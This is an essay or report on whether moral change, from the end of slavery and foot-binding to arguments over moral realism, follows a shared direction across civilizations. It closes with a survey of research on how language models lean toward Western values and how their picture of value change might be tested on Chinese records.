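In 9 CE the Chinese emperor Wang Mang forbade the buying and selling of slaves. He complained in his edict that they were penned up in markets like cattle and horses, and appealed to the principle that human beings are the noblest of all creatures. He did not free anyone, and he lifted the ban three years later. In 35 CE, after Wang Mang's overthrow, the emperor Guangwu cited the same principle when he ruled that masters who killed their slaves should not get lighter sentences. Slavery remained legal in China for almost 1,900 more years.

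These edicts are good evidence that people can find arguments against slavery without Western influence, and equally good evidence that such arguments may have no lasting effect. Landowners depended on slaves, no organized movement demanded their freedom, and a new emperor could cancel the last one's decrees.

Japan's early restrictions had a narrower purpose. In 1587 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was unifying the country, banned the sale of Japanese people abroad after learning that Portuguese merchants were buying them. In the following decade his armies carried off tens of thousands of Koreans, and Portuguese merchants bought some of them. Hideyoshi was protecting his own subjects, so coding the ban as a gain for moral universalism would be a mistake. The Tokugawa shoguns later banned the sale of people within Japan, but families continued to hand daughters over to brothels under long contracts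 for an advance payment.

A mass movement against the slave trade grew in Britain, where nearly 400,000 people signed petitions in 1792 and Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. The historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because it no longer paid. Seymour Drescher replied that the slave colonies were still profitable in 1807, and Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. These findings make it hard to believe that Britain acted mainly to save money. Economic change may still have contributed, since Valentín Figueroa and Vasiliki Fouka link support for abolition to the Industrial Revolution, which they argue gave influence to new groups with new values.

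Elsewhere, outside pressure was a major cause of abolition. The Royal Navy seized slave ships in Brazilian harbours in 1850, and Brazil outlawed the trade within months. Britain threatened Zanzibar with a blockade in 1873 to close its slave market. Dozens of countries abolished slavery during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but treaties and force played such a large part that we can't count each one as an independent moral discovery. Haiti is the clearest exception, because enslaved people there freed themselves in a revolt that began in 1791.

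Foreign pressure also contributed to lasting abolition in East Asia. In 1872 a Japanese court freed the Chinese labourers on a Peruvian ship, the *Maria Luz*. The captain's lawyer pointed out that Japan enforced similar contracts on its own prostitutes, and the embarrassed government cancelled those contracts within weeks. Licensed brothels soon brought them back in another form. China abolished slavery in 1910 as part of a legal revision that reformers hoped would persuade foreign powers to give up their separate courts in China, but families went on selling girls as household servants for decades.

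### The end of foot-binding

Foot-binding had Chinese critics long before missionaries arrived in numbers, though this early opposition had little effect on the practice. The Qing dynasty's Manchu rulers banned it in 1664 and dropped the ban four years later. Li Ruzhen's novel *Flowers in the Mirror*, from the 1820s, describes in painful detail how a merchant has his own feet bound after he strays into a country ruled by women.

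Footbinding then declined very quickly. In Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing, about 99 percent of girls had bound feet in 1889, 94 percent in 1899 and none in 1919. Extending the trend from 1889 to 1899 would have predicted 84 percent for 1919.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie explains the speed by treating foot-binding as a convention. As long as men's families insisted on bound feet, parents who spared their daughter might leave her unmarried, even if they hated the custom. Reform societies solved this problem by having members pledge not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, so a girl with natural feet could count on finding a husband. Missionaries founded the first such society in the 1870s, and Chinese reformers soon organized their own. One of them, Kang Youwei, told the emperor in 1898 that nothing brought China more foreign ridicule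 than foot-binding.

Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates give an economic explanation of footbinding in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), based on interviews with 1,800 elderly women in rural China. Many remembered spinning and weaving as young children. Bossen and Gates argue that footbinding kept girls sitting at this work, which brought in money, and that the practice died out when factory-made thread and cloth made the work worthless.

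Chinese critics supplied the argument against footbinding, foreigners added shame and a method of organizing, and factories may have removed a reason to continue. The effects of the campaign and of factory goods are hard to separate because both reached many places in the same decades. The best test would be villages that had one without the other. If Bossen and Gates are right, footbinding should have lasted longest where girls' handwork still paid, regardless of the pledges reformers had made to each other. Their interviews do link footbinding to handwork, but it is hard to tell from them how much each family had heard of the campaign.

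The explanations also differ on whether values changed. On Mackie's account, many parents may have disliked binding for generations, so the custom could have collapsed without a matching change in their values. On the economic account, parents could have stopped without thinking that binding had been wrong. In either case, a record of practices would appear to show a moral revolution.

### Where each kind of trend should carry over

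If particular conditions caused a moral trend, it should carry over only to societies that share them. If security is the cause, a direction learned from Britain should hold in countries that are becoming safer and richer, and reverse in those that are becoming poorer. Modern values in nineteenth-century Chinese fiction declined alongside the economy, which would fit this prediction. If kinship is the cause, a country that grows rich while its people still live, marry and do business within extended families should keep much of its communal morality.

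Diffusion makes the transfer of moral change between societies easy but fragile. It requires no particular level of wealth or type of family, only contact with a source that people admire or fear. But the forecast depends on whom a society copies. A country that liberalized to win the approval of European governments may change course if it starts looking to China or Saudi Arabia instead, and no one could predict that change from the country's own past.

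If arguments cause moral change, as Strimling and colleagues believe, its direction should transfer most widely, since people argue everywhere. Wang Mang's edict counts against the simplest version of this view. The emperor himself made the argument, yet the edict failed because nothing sustained it. Arguments may still set the direction, while other conditions determine whether and when a society changes.

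## Whether a shared trend is evidence of moral progress

According to moral argument theory, certain arguments persuade people almost everywhere, but their persuasiveness doesn't make them sound. Some philosophers go further and treat a trend shared by many societies as evidence that people are discovering moral truths, as astronomers in Japan, Egypt and France have come to agree on the age of the Earth. If they are right, the direction of moral change would help show which changes are improvements.

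### Huemer's argument from history

The fullest case for this inference comes from Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. Huemer is a moral realist, someone who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. By liberalism he means a broad outlook in which people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, a reply to Huemer, sets the argument out in steps. Shortened, they are:

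1. Societies have been converging on liberal practices and values, on many unrelated issues.
2. If there are moral truths that people can grasp, we should expect convergence.
3. If there are none, we should expect values to drift apart.
4. The best explanation of the convergence is therefore that liberalism is true and people are coming to recognize it.

Huemer's evidence for the first step includes the end of legal slavery in every country, votes for women, the decline of torture and the collapse of the European empires. Democracy spread from no countries in 1800 to about half of all countries, and Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. He finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

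Huemer also explains how people could move toward the truth without seeing it clearly. Self-interest, upbringing and evolved feelings distort everyone's moral beliefs, but in each generation a few people are slightly less biased than the rest. In 1689, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted the first step, later reformers could argue for the next. Huemer thinks reformers often win because they reason better than their opponents and hold more influential positions. On this account, moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and people tend to abolish what they generally regard as unjust, so the injustice of slavery made abolition predictable but didn't cause it.

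The first step is weaker than it looks because it treats a shared direction as convergence. Since 1981, countries' values have mostly grown further apart, even where many countries moved in the same direction. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes a similar objection about the longer run, concluding that we have seen change rather than convergence. Slavery law has converged, since no state now permits slavery. But support for equal rights for immigrants has probably fallen, which is the kind of counterexample Huemer found hard to think of.

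The starting date matters too. Huemer describes a trend that has lasted for millennia. Cofnas draws on anthropologists who think that nomadic hunter-gatherers enforced equality among adult men, and that kings, nobles and harsh hierarchies came with farming. If so, the modern trend is partly a return to something older. (It is only partly a return, because these bands often fought their neighbours and their equality seldom covered women.)

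Some of the evidence also concerns practices rather than values. Cofnas points out that the American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s because policing improved, and that no one thinks Americans disapproved of murder less back then.

### How far should the trend move the odds?

Suppose that someone gives even odds to two accounts of history. On the realist account, people are gradually grasping moral truths. On the economic account, growing wealth changed their values, and there were no moral truths to grasp. Suppose also that a broad liberal trend has a probability of 0.6 on the realist account and 0.5 on the economic one. By Bayes' theorem,

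P(realist account, given the trend) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

The trend is what a realist would expect, but it barely changes the odds because the rival account predicts it almost as well.

Huemer would say that 0.5 is far too generous to the rival account. He asks whether it can be a coincidence that slavery became unprofitable just as other causes were making torture, war and dictatorship less popular. If ten issues each had a separate cause and an even chance of moving in the liberal direction, the chance of all ten doing so would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Replacing 0.5 with this figure raises the probability of the realist account to 0.998.

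But if a single cause, such as greater security, moved all ten issues, they would rise or fall together and the probability would return to roughly 0.5. This is Galton's problem again, applied to issues instead of countries. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the issues moved independently.

The calculation also treats realism and liberal realism as the same thing. A Confucian or a Catholic can be a realist and would not expect history to vindicate liberalism. Huemer says only that liberalism should rank high among the plausible candidates for moral truth. Suppose a realist gave liberalism a probability of 0.25 before looking at history, and thought a liberal trend had a probability of 0.6 if liberalism is true and 0.2 if another moral view is true. The probability of the trend given realism would then be 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3. Because this is lower than the economic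 account's 0.5, the trend would reduce confidence in realism from 0.5 to about 0.38. It would still double the probability of liberalism given realism, from 0.25 to 0.5.

These numbers are invented. Whatever numbers a reader chooses, the argument works only if the trend is improbable under a rival hypothesis and there is a good reason, independent of the trend, to think that liberalism is the moral truth.

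### Other explanations of the trend

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster challenges the claim of coincidence. The opponents of slavery also opposed racism, the women's movement borrowed the language of rights from other struggles, and the spread of democracy was linked to the end of empire. Societies also influenced one another. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 at the United Nations after a war they had all lived through, so its wide acceptance did not come from separate discoveries.

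Hopster adds that societies with similar economies face similar problems of cooperation and tend to find similar solutions. People also dislike being inconsistent, so someone who has granted rights to one group comes under pressure to grant them to the next. Neither process requires a moral truth independent of human minds. Hopster thinks the trend is less general than Huemer suggests, partly because Huemer chose favourable examples and looked at history from a Western perspective, but he accepts that a broad shift has occurred over the past two centuries.

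Hopster's best point is about timing. People had good arguments against slavery long before the nineteenth century, as Wang Mang's edict of 9 CE shows. If recognizing the truth ended slavery, we need to know why recognition achieved so little for so long. Hopster answers that abolition needed a workable alternative, which wage labour eventually provided.

Cofnas offers a simpler cause, self-interest. Most people don't want to be at the bottom of a harsh hierarchy, and they resist when they can. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the new state constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France, the revolutionaries proclaimed the rights of man in 1789 but banned women's political clubs in 1793. Excluding women would be odd if the revolutionaries had discovered the truth of human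 equality, but not if they wanted better treatment for themselves.

Self-interest can't explain why people with nothing to gain joined these causes. Cofnas attributes their support to empathy, which grows as daily life becomes safer. He argues that empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce, so it gives no independent access to moral truth. He concludes that convergence alone supports neither realists nor their opponents, because both can predict it.

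### What a realist can answer

A moral realist can accept most of this history. The realist can say that slaveholders had a strong motive not to see that slavery was wrong, and that wage labour weakened this motive. On this view, economic change explains the timing, but people came to see slavery as wrong because it was wrong. But the economic explanation seems complete without that claim about moral truth. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that moral views can converge through causes other than reasoning, so the realist needs separate evidence that these views converged for the right reasons.

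Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, suggests another way to defend realism. On a view that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, moral truths are truths about what serves people's ends in the long run. If that is correct, people who adopt liberal values out of self-interest are approaching the moral truth, and Cofnas's history supports realism after all. This realism differs from Huemer's, in which moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants. It also has trouble protecting anyone who can't retaliate against mistreatment. Concern for animals has grown, as Cofnas notes, even though they can't retaliate.

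A further problem for Huemer's own version is that he grants that moral truths may have no effects on anything, including people's beliefs. Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, asks how such truths could guide history. Upbringing, prejudice and loyalty to one's group shape moral beliefs. If these influences are unconnected to the moral truths, they have probably led people astray. If they are connected, no good explanation of moral progress seems to account for the connection. Huemer replies that mathematical truths cause nothing either, yet people know them. The comparison helps, but a mathematician can check a proof line by line, and no one has a comparable way to check the claim that liberalism is correct.

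In the global survey of universalism, graduates in poorer countries were less universalist than other people, whereas education might be expected to widen moral concern everywhere if reflective people have greater moral insight. The finding doesn't refute Huemer, because his argument requires only a few perceptive reformers and a degree doesn't prove moral insight. But it fits more easily with the idea that universities pass on the values of the local elite.

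One can reject Huemer's argument and still believe in moral progress. *Moral Teleology* argues that progress is real and attributes much of it to cultural evolution, but denies that moral realism can explain it.

### Does a lack of convergence refute progress?

Critics of realism, by contrast, have long argued that societies would not disagree so much if there were moral truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) collects several realist replies. Some disagreements are really about facts, as when people differ over the death penalty because they differ about its effects. Others come from self-interest, prejudice or too little reflection. Derek Parfit added that people have pursued ethics without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement.

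The hardest cases for realists are disagreements that would survive full information and careful thought. A much-discussed candidate is the culture of honour in the American South, which permits a harsh response to a minor insult. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen traced it to settlers from herding regions, where a man with a reputation for violent retaliation was less likely to lose his cattle. Neither the people who accept this norm nor those who reject it seem to have their facts wrong. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there is no agreed list of the errors and biases that would have to be removed first, so it is too early to estimate confidently how much disagreement would remain.

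The same vagueness lets a realist treat convergence as a sign that people are finding the truth and its absence as a sign only that they are biased, so that no result could count against the view. But by probability theory, if a shared trend is evidence for realism, its absence must be evidence against it. With the numbers used earlier, the absence of a trend has a probability of 0.4 on the realist account and 0.5 on the economic one, so it should lower the probability of the realist account from 0.5 to about 0.44. This change is small, like the earlier gain, because the two accounts give similar probabilities.

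Moral progress in one society, such as the end of foot-binding in China, doesn't depend on all societies agreeing. But persistent disagreement among societies casts doubt on the idea that moral progress has a single endpoint.

### More than one good morality

In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (Wong, 2023), David Wong argues that there is a "bounded plurality" of true and most justified moralities, and he rejects the idea of a single destination for moral change. He describes moralities as human creations that help people cooperate and help each person integrate conflicting motives. In his view, human nature limits which moralities can do this, but more than one can.

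Wong's main comparison is between traditions that put relationships and community first and traditions that put personal autonomy and rights first. Both usually recognize the same values but rank them differently. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Natural Moralities*, a review of Wong's earlier book, explains that he takes moral ambivalence seriously, in which a person sees why someone else would reasonably rank shared values another way. For example, a daughter who turns down a job abroad to look after her father may understand why a friend would have taken it, and the friend may understand why she stayed.

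On Wong's view, a rise in autonomy at the expense of family duty would be a move from one acceptable morality toward another, and so neither progress nor decline. Progress would still be possible within each tradition. For example, the Chinese surveys found more gratitude toward parents and less submission to them, which could be an improvement by a standard that many Confucians would accept.

A critic can ask Wong where the bounds lie and who speaks for a tradition. The father in the example may find a relationship-centred morality more satisfactory than his daughter does. Since most of the variation in values lies within countries, such disagreements are probably as common within a tradition as between traditions.

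Buchanan and Powell argue instead that moral progress depends on conditions. They call inclusive morality a luxury good because it spreads widely and lasts only where people have escaped the dangers of early human life. They describe human moral psychology as "adaptively plastic", meaning it can develop toward inclusion or exclusion depending on the surroundings. Gains in inclusion can therefore erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. For example, a politician could narrow voters' moral concern by persuading them that foreigners bring disease and crime, even if the actual danger hasn't changed.

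On this account, a shared trend shows that many societies have enjoyed similar conditions, and a reversal in one of those societies is not surprising. Buchanan and Powell warn that the recent trend toward inclusion is not inevitable and perhaps not even probable.

The theory fits some of the evidence poorly. Cofnas objects that it can't explain the improved treatment of women, because men never oppressed women out of fear that they were a dangerous foreign group. The global survey is also hard to reconcile with the theory, since universalism didn't rise with wealth and was highest in Ethiopia, where a civil war broke out during the survey period. Income is a crude measure of safety, and a question about dividing imaginary money may not detect fear of outsiders. Even so, if universalism is a luxury good, it should not be highest in a poor country on the edge of war.

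### Histories of decline and return

The belief that history tends toward improvement is a product of particular times and places. Many writers have seen decline or repetition as the normal course of history. This outlook is not limited to Asia, since the Greek poet Hesiod described a fall from a golden race of men to an iron one.

In the *Analects*, Confucius calls himself a transmitter rather than an innovator and looks to the early Zhou dynasty as a model. Mencius, his most influential follower, describes a world that alternates between order and disorder. The *Book of Rites* has Confucius describe an age of Great Unity, when people did not love only their own parents or care only for their own children, and widows, orphans and the sick had support. In the lesser age that followed, each family looked after its own, and rulers needed rituals, walls and armies to keep the peace.

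This reverses the order of Singer's expanding circle, because wide concern comes first and family morality is the second-best arrangement that replaced it. The passage's author would disagree with a modern universalist about the course of history, but they would largely agree about what counts as an improvement.

Chinese thinkers also had ideas of progress. In the second century CE, the scholar He Xiu divided the period covered by the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, a chronicle of the state of Lu, into three ages. The chronicle treats only Lu as an insider in the first age, adds the other Chinese states in the second, and includes foreign peoples in the third. He Xiu was interpreting how the text assigns praise and blame rather than describing events, because the period itself became more disorderly. In the late nineteenth century, Kang Youwei, the campaigner against foot-binding, combined the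 three ages with the Great Unity, a golden age traditionally placed in the past, and moved it into the future. He had read about the West by then, so his version is not an independent case.

A Buddhist discourse in the Pali canon, the *Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta*, tells of a long decline followed by recovery. A king stops giving to the poor. Poverty leads to theft, theft to weapons and weapons to killing, and as conduct worsens, human life shortens from 80,000 years to ten. After a week of slaughter, the survivors resolve to stop killing, and their descendants live longer and longer until a new Buddha appears. Hardship drives the decline in this story, a theory of moral change that Buchanan and Powell might recognize.

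Sometimes the verdicts do conflict. Early Buddhist texts report that the Buddha expected his teaching to last 500 years instead of 1,000 because he had admitted women to the monastic order. Many scholars suspect that later monks composed the prediction. Whoever wrote it treated the admission of women as a cause of decline, while the English reader would count it as a gain for equality.

Where antiquity carries the most authority, reformers have good reason to describe a new idea as an old one. Wang Mang, for example, blamed the Qin dynasty for slave markets and presented his ban on them as a return to ancient ways. A researcher who scores the wording of such a record may miss the change.

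### Progress as a justification of empire

The idea of progress has done a good deal of political harm. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if the aim was their improvement. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the powers with interests in Africa promised to help suppress slavery there. The conference strengthened King Leopold of Belgium's claim to the Congo, where his administration forced people to collect rubber under threat of mutilation and death.

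In *The End of Progress* (2016), the philosopher Amy Allen argues mainly against Jürgen Habermas and Axel Honneth, who defend modern norms of freedom and equality partly as the outcome of a historical learning process. Allen objects that this makes modern Europe the most advanced stage and places other societies behind it, a ranking that colonial governments used to justify their rule. She separates progress as a claimed fact about the past from progress as a goal for the future, and thinks people can fight for a more just society without believing that history has been leading up to them.

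A belief can be true even if colonial officials misused it. Slavery in Africa was wrong whatever Leopold said about it. Allen's critique has more force as a warning about who judges moral progress. Huemer himself lists the belief that one's own group is better than others among the biases that culture produces. The belief that one's own civilization is ahead of the rest looks similar and should be treated with the same suspicion.

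Allen remains committed to freedom and equality, but holds that their justification depends on a historical context and that people should be modest about it. A critic may wonder whether this leaves her enough to say to someone who rejects those values. Allen can offer reasons from within her own tradition and listen to reasons from others, but she can't appeal to history to settle the disagreement.

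In the 1990s, some Asian leaders, including Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, argued that Asian societies valued order and discipline above Western-style freedom. Amartya Sen answered that tolerance and freedom also have sources outside the West. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka had edicts carved in stone that urged people to honour one another's sects. In the 1590s, when the Roman Inquisition was trying Giordano Bruno for heresy, the Mughal emperor Akbar was defending religious tolerance in India. Confucius, asked how to serve a ruler, advised telling him the truth even if it offended him.

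Sen doesn't claim that these men were modern liberals, and he notes that Western classics also contain plenty of authoritarian thought. Anyone can find quotations in a long tradition to support either side. But his examples do show that a person in India or China who judges a change by the standard of tolerance isn't necessarily borrowing a foreign one, which answers part of Allen's worry.

Finding the same value in many traditions doesn't establish a shared direction of change, because the value may not be growing more influential in any of them. In Mughal India, for example, Akbar abolished a tax on non-Muslims in 1564, and his great-grandson Aurangzeb brought it back in 1679.

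### Defending universalism by what it does

The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Philip Kitcher judge a moral change by how people arrived at it, rather than by whether it fits a trend. On their view, we can trust a moral conclusion more if everyone it affects had a hearing, just as doctors trust a drug more after a double-blind trial. Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, object that this method already assumes moral universalism. An aristocrat who thinks peasants don't count, for example, will see no reason to ask them.

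Blunden and Lane therefore try to restore confidence in universalism by showing what purpose it serves, an approach called pragmatic genealogy. They argue that universalist norms help people cooperate in large groups of strangers. Size alone doesn't create a need for such norms, because clans can organize large-scale cooperation while remaining hostile to outsiders. They suggest that the need became pressing in medieval Europe once the Church's marriage rules had weakened the clans. A merchant who moved to a town full of strangers had to be trustworthy to people who weren't relatives, and had to find trustworthy people among them.

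The norms work only if people hold them for their own sake. Someone who treats strangers fairly only while it benefits them will eventually be found out, and a reputation for dropping one's principles is hard to repair. This helps explain why the norms also cover people with whom nobody expects to trade. A merchant who preaches equal respect and then cheats a beggar gives potential partners reason to doubt him.

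The evidence that universalist norms benefit societies is mainly economic. Blunden and Lane cite research in which countries with less favouritism toward relatives and compatriots had better institutions, and countries with better institutions were more productive. Other research links looser kinship ties to greater prosperity. But if universalist norms make societies prosper, it is puzzling that richer countries weren't more universalist in the global survey.

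The way the survey measures universalism may be part of the explanation. Blunden and Lane define universalism as the view that all human beings have equal moral standing, which allows parents to put their own children first. But the survey counts any preference for a relative over a stranger as a departure from universalism. A Chinese respondent who gives most of the money to a cousin may feel a strong duty to family and still believe that the stranger has equal moral standing.

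They make clear that their defence is also conditional. They address people who already depend on cooperation with strangers and are committed to universalism but have begun to doubt it. The defence gives these people a reason to keep their commitment, whether or not the rest of the world is moving the same way. It offers much less to a community whose members still farm, marry and trade within their clans, unless they expect to need the trust of strangers.

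## Testing and correcting a direction that an AI system learned from one tradition

Merchants in a port city and members of a farming clan may now take moral questions to the same chatbot. If its developers trained it to extend a direction of moral change learned from English texts, it would apply that direction to both groups. Researchers have measured how far language models already lean toward Western values, but they have only begun to study how the models represent value change.

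### The lean toward Western answers

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues gave language models psychological tests and found that the answers most resembled those of people in rich Western democracies. Those models are long out of date, but newer models lean the same way. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), Nguyen and Ahmad tried to place twelve models on a map of national values. Two refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell on the side that stresses self-expression over economic and physical security.

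The models' exact positions on the map mean much less. In 42 percent of model-question pairs, rewording and random variation together had a larger effect than the typical difference between models. Changing the prompt's tone moved one model 2.4 points, about the distance between some countries' positions.

Models also estimate moral attitudes more accurately for some countries than for others. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) had 20 models rate how acceptable various behaviours are in each of 64 countries, then correlated the ratings with survey answers. The correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. Even 0.61 may overstate how well the models capture differences between countries. People nearly everywhere condemn wife-beating more than divorce, so a model can score fairly well by giving every country the same ratings.

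Asking a model a moral question in another language can change its answer, but doesn't reliably produce the answer that speakers of that language would give. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models moral dilemmas in six languages. On one set of dilemmas, which native speakers of each language had also judged, the models matched English speakers best (an F1 score of 0.75) and did worst with Arabic speakers (0.47) and Hindi speakers (0.32). The model that the team examined most closely gave similar explanations across languages, reasoning mainly from consequences in all of them except Hindi, where it relied most on duty. Some of the gap for Hindi may reflect the models' weaker command of the language rather than a difference in values.

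Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, studied advice, which is closer to what people use chatbots for. Three models advised users from ten countries on dilemmas such as an arranged marriage, and two other models rated the advice from 1 (the group comes first) to 5 (the individual comes first). The advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than expected from local survey answers, with the largest gap in Nigeria (1.85 points). In Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than expected, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes.

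A simpler possible explanation is that the model gave everyone the same advice. Japan had the highest survey score of the ten countries and Nigeria the lowest, so uniform advice would overshoot in Nigeria and fall short in Japan. The average gap is a rough figure, because the audit compared advice about arranged marriage with survey answers about divorce.

A model may predict local opinion better than its own answers match it. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models. Translating the questions into the local language moved the answers of three models slightly further from local answers. Asking how a person from the country would answer brought answers closest to local ones for three of the four. For GPT-5.4, it reduced the average distance from 0.34 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

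### A wrong level or a wrong direction

All these studies look only at the level of values at one time. A model could correctly estimate a country's acceptance of divorce at 0.30 but treat it as rising when it was falling. That model would pass every test described so far and still make a bad forecast.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models with several waves of the World Values Survey. This comparison can show which past year a model's answers resemble, but not which way the model would predict a country's values to change. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested this by asking four recent models how people in 40 countries would have answered ten survey questions in each survey year since about 1999. They combined the answers into two scores, one for secular values and one for self-expression,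 and used them to map each country's path over time.

The models placed most countries well. Their average error was between 0.15 and 0.24, while the average country lies 0.40 from the centre of the map. When the prompt gave no year, their answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one.

The direction also looked right, with a median cosine similarity of 0.71 to 0.89 between the models' paths and the real ones. But nearly all 40 countries moved broadly toward secular values and self-expression, so a model could score this well by moving every country in that direction. Daryani and colleagues therefore shuffled each model's movements between periods, which should have made the fit worse if the model had correctly predicted when a country changed course. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed every version of this test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed some, and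 Qwen3.6-Plus passed none.

In the ten countries where values had moved steadily, the models reproduced only 45 to 68 percent of the change. In four countries where values had barely changed, the models showed more change than the surveys did. In six countries, including India, Indonesia and Zimbabwe, values had turned back. The models reproduced this reversal, with at least half of the actual movement, in 4 of 24 cases. These are the errors to expect from a system that has learned a general pattern of modernization better than the histories of individual countries.

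Even this study tests recall more than prediction, because the survey results were public before the companies trained these models. No one has yet measured whether the models would forecast that India will follow a Western pattern.

### How much do civilizations differ?

Pulling a country's trend toward a common one isn't always a mistake. If only a few hundred poems survive from a kingdom, its apparent trend may be an accident of survival, and other societies are a useful guide to what is plausible. Partial pooling is the standard statistical way to strike the balance:

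estimate = w × own trend + (1 − w) × average trend, where w = t / (t + s)

Here t is the variance between civilizations in their true trends, and s is the sampling variance that comes from measuring one society's trend with a limited record. A society's own record gets more weight when civilizations differ more, and less weight when that record is noisier.

Suppose a value fell by 0.1 in one society's record, while the average across civilizations is a rise of 0.3. With t = 0.04 and s = 0.01, w is 0.8, and the estimate is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.02, a slight fall. If civilizations were much more alike, with t = 0.0025, w would be 0.2 and the estimate would be +0.22, a clear rise. The forecast from the same records therefore depends heavily on t.

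It also determines how far to trust a forecast for a society with no usable record. The best guess for such a society is the average trend, +0.3. If true trends follow a bell curve around that average, the chance that the value actually declines in that society is about 7 percent when t = 0.04 and 23 percent when t = 0.16.

English texts alone aren't enough to estimate t, because measuring variance between civilizations requires data from at least two. Adding more English texts makes s smaller, which gives a more precise estimate of the English trend. Treating Britain and America as two cases would make t look too small, because they share a language and much of their history (Galton's problem again). A developer who applies the English direction unchanged to China in effect assumes that t is close to zero.

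Adding a second civilization makes it possible to estimate the variance of the measured trends, but the estimate is barely useful. With two independent trends, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a fifth of the estimate to a thousand times it. With five trends, it still runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times it.

### Forecasting a tradition the system has never read

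A more direct check is to forecast moral change in a tradition not used in training. The following design is an illustration, since no published study appears to have carried it out.

1. Choose the values, the dates and the measure of error in advance, with the help of people who know both literatures.
2. Estimate the direction of moral change in English texts between, say, 1600 and 1800.
3. Freeze it, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the Chinese results.
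4. Measure the same values in Chinese texts from around 1600 and add the English changes to get a forecast for 1800.
5. Compare the forecast with Chinese texts from around 1800, and with two simpler forecasts. One assumes no change since 1600, and the other extends China's own trend from before 1600.

Stopping at 1800 keeps out most Western influence, which would make the English forecast look better than it deserves.

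Societies A and B from the start of this report show how the scoring works. The figures for B's own past trend are new and also invented.

| Value | Actual change in B | Forecast from A | No change | B's own past trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal autonomy | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Religious authority | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Care for outsiders | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Average error | – | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
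| Average squared error | – | 0.057 | 0.047 | 0.007 |

A's direction is slightly more accurate than assuming no change when scored by average error, but less accurate when scored by squared error, which gives more weight to the large mistake about religious authority. A researcher who could choose the measure after seeing the scores could report either result. Forecasts based on B's own past are much more accurate on both measures, so nobody would need A's history to forecast B.

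Forecasts based on a society's own past can also be wrong, as they would have been in China, where opinion on several questions reversed after 2013. The test would have to work for several traditions with little contact between them, rather than just one, before anyone could call the direction general.

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) published the closest design, in *Beyond Static Snapshots*. They had language models predict how 28 groups of Chinese and 23 groups of Americans, such as middle-aged women with higher education, answered the World Values Survey in 2017 and 2018. With no information about earlier answers, one model scored 60 out of 100 for China. Training on the two previous surveys raised its score to 71, and adding relevant news events raised it to 82.

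Both countries' earlier answers were in the training data, so this is not a test of transfer. The comparison also lacks a baseline that predicts no change. The trained models were given each group's previous answer, and copying it might score well because a group's most common answer often stays the same from one survey to the next. The developers' training data may also have included reports of the results, which were already public.

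### Language models that have read only old books

ProgressGym's historical models started from a modern model, and their output still reflected many of its opinions. Several teams have since trained models from scratch on old texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest such model in English. Its nearest counterpart in Classical Chinese is *Lüshi-1840*, from October 2026.

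| | talkie | Lüshi-1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 0.98 billion |
| Training text | 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) | 1.28 billion characters from 12,262 books |
| Main kinds of text | Books, newspapers, journals, patents, case law | Official histories, commentaries on the classics, Buddhist and Daoist scriptures |
| Intended cutoff | End of 1930 | 1840 |
| Signs of later material | Knows of the United Nations and the division of Germany | Notes by a 1924 editor, and four books that may be later than 1840 |
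| Can hold a conversation | Yes | No |

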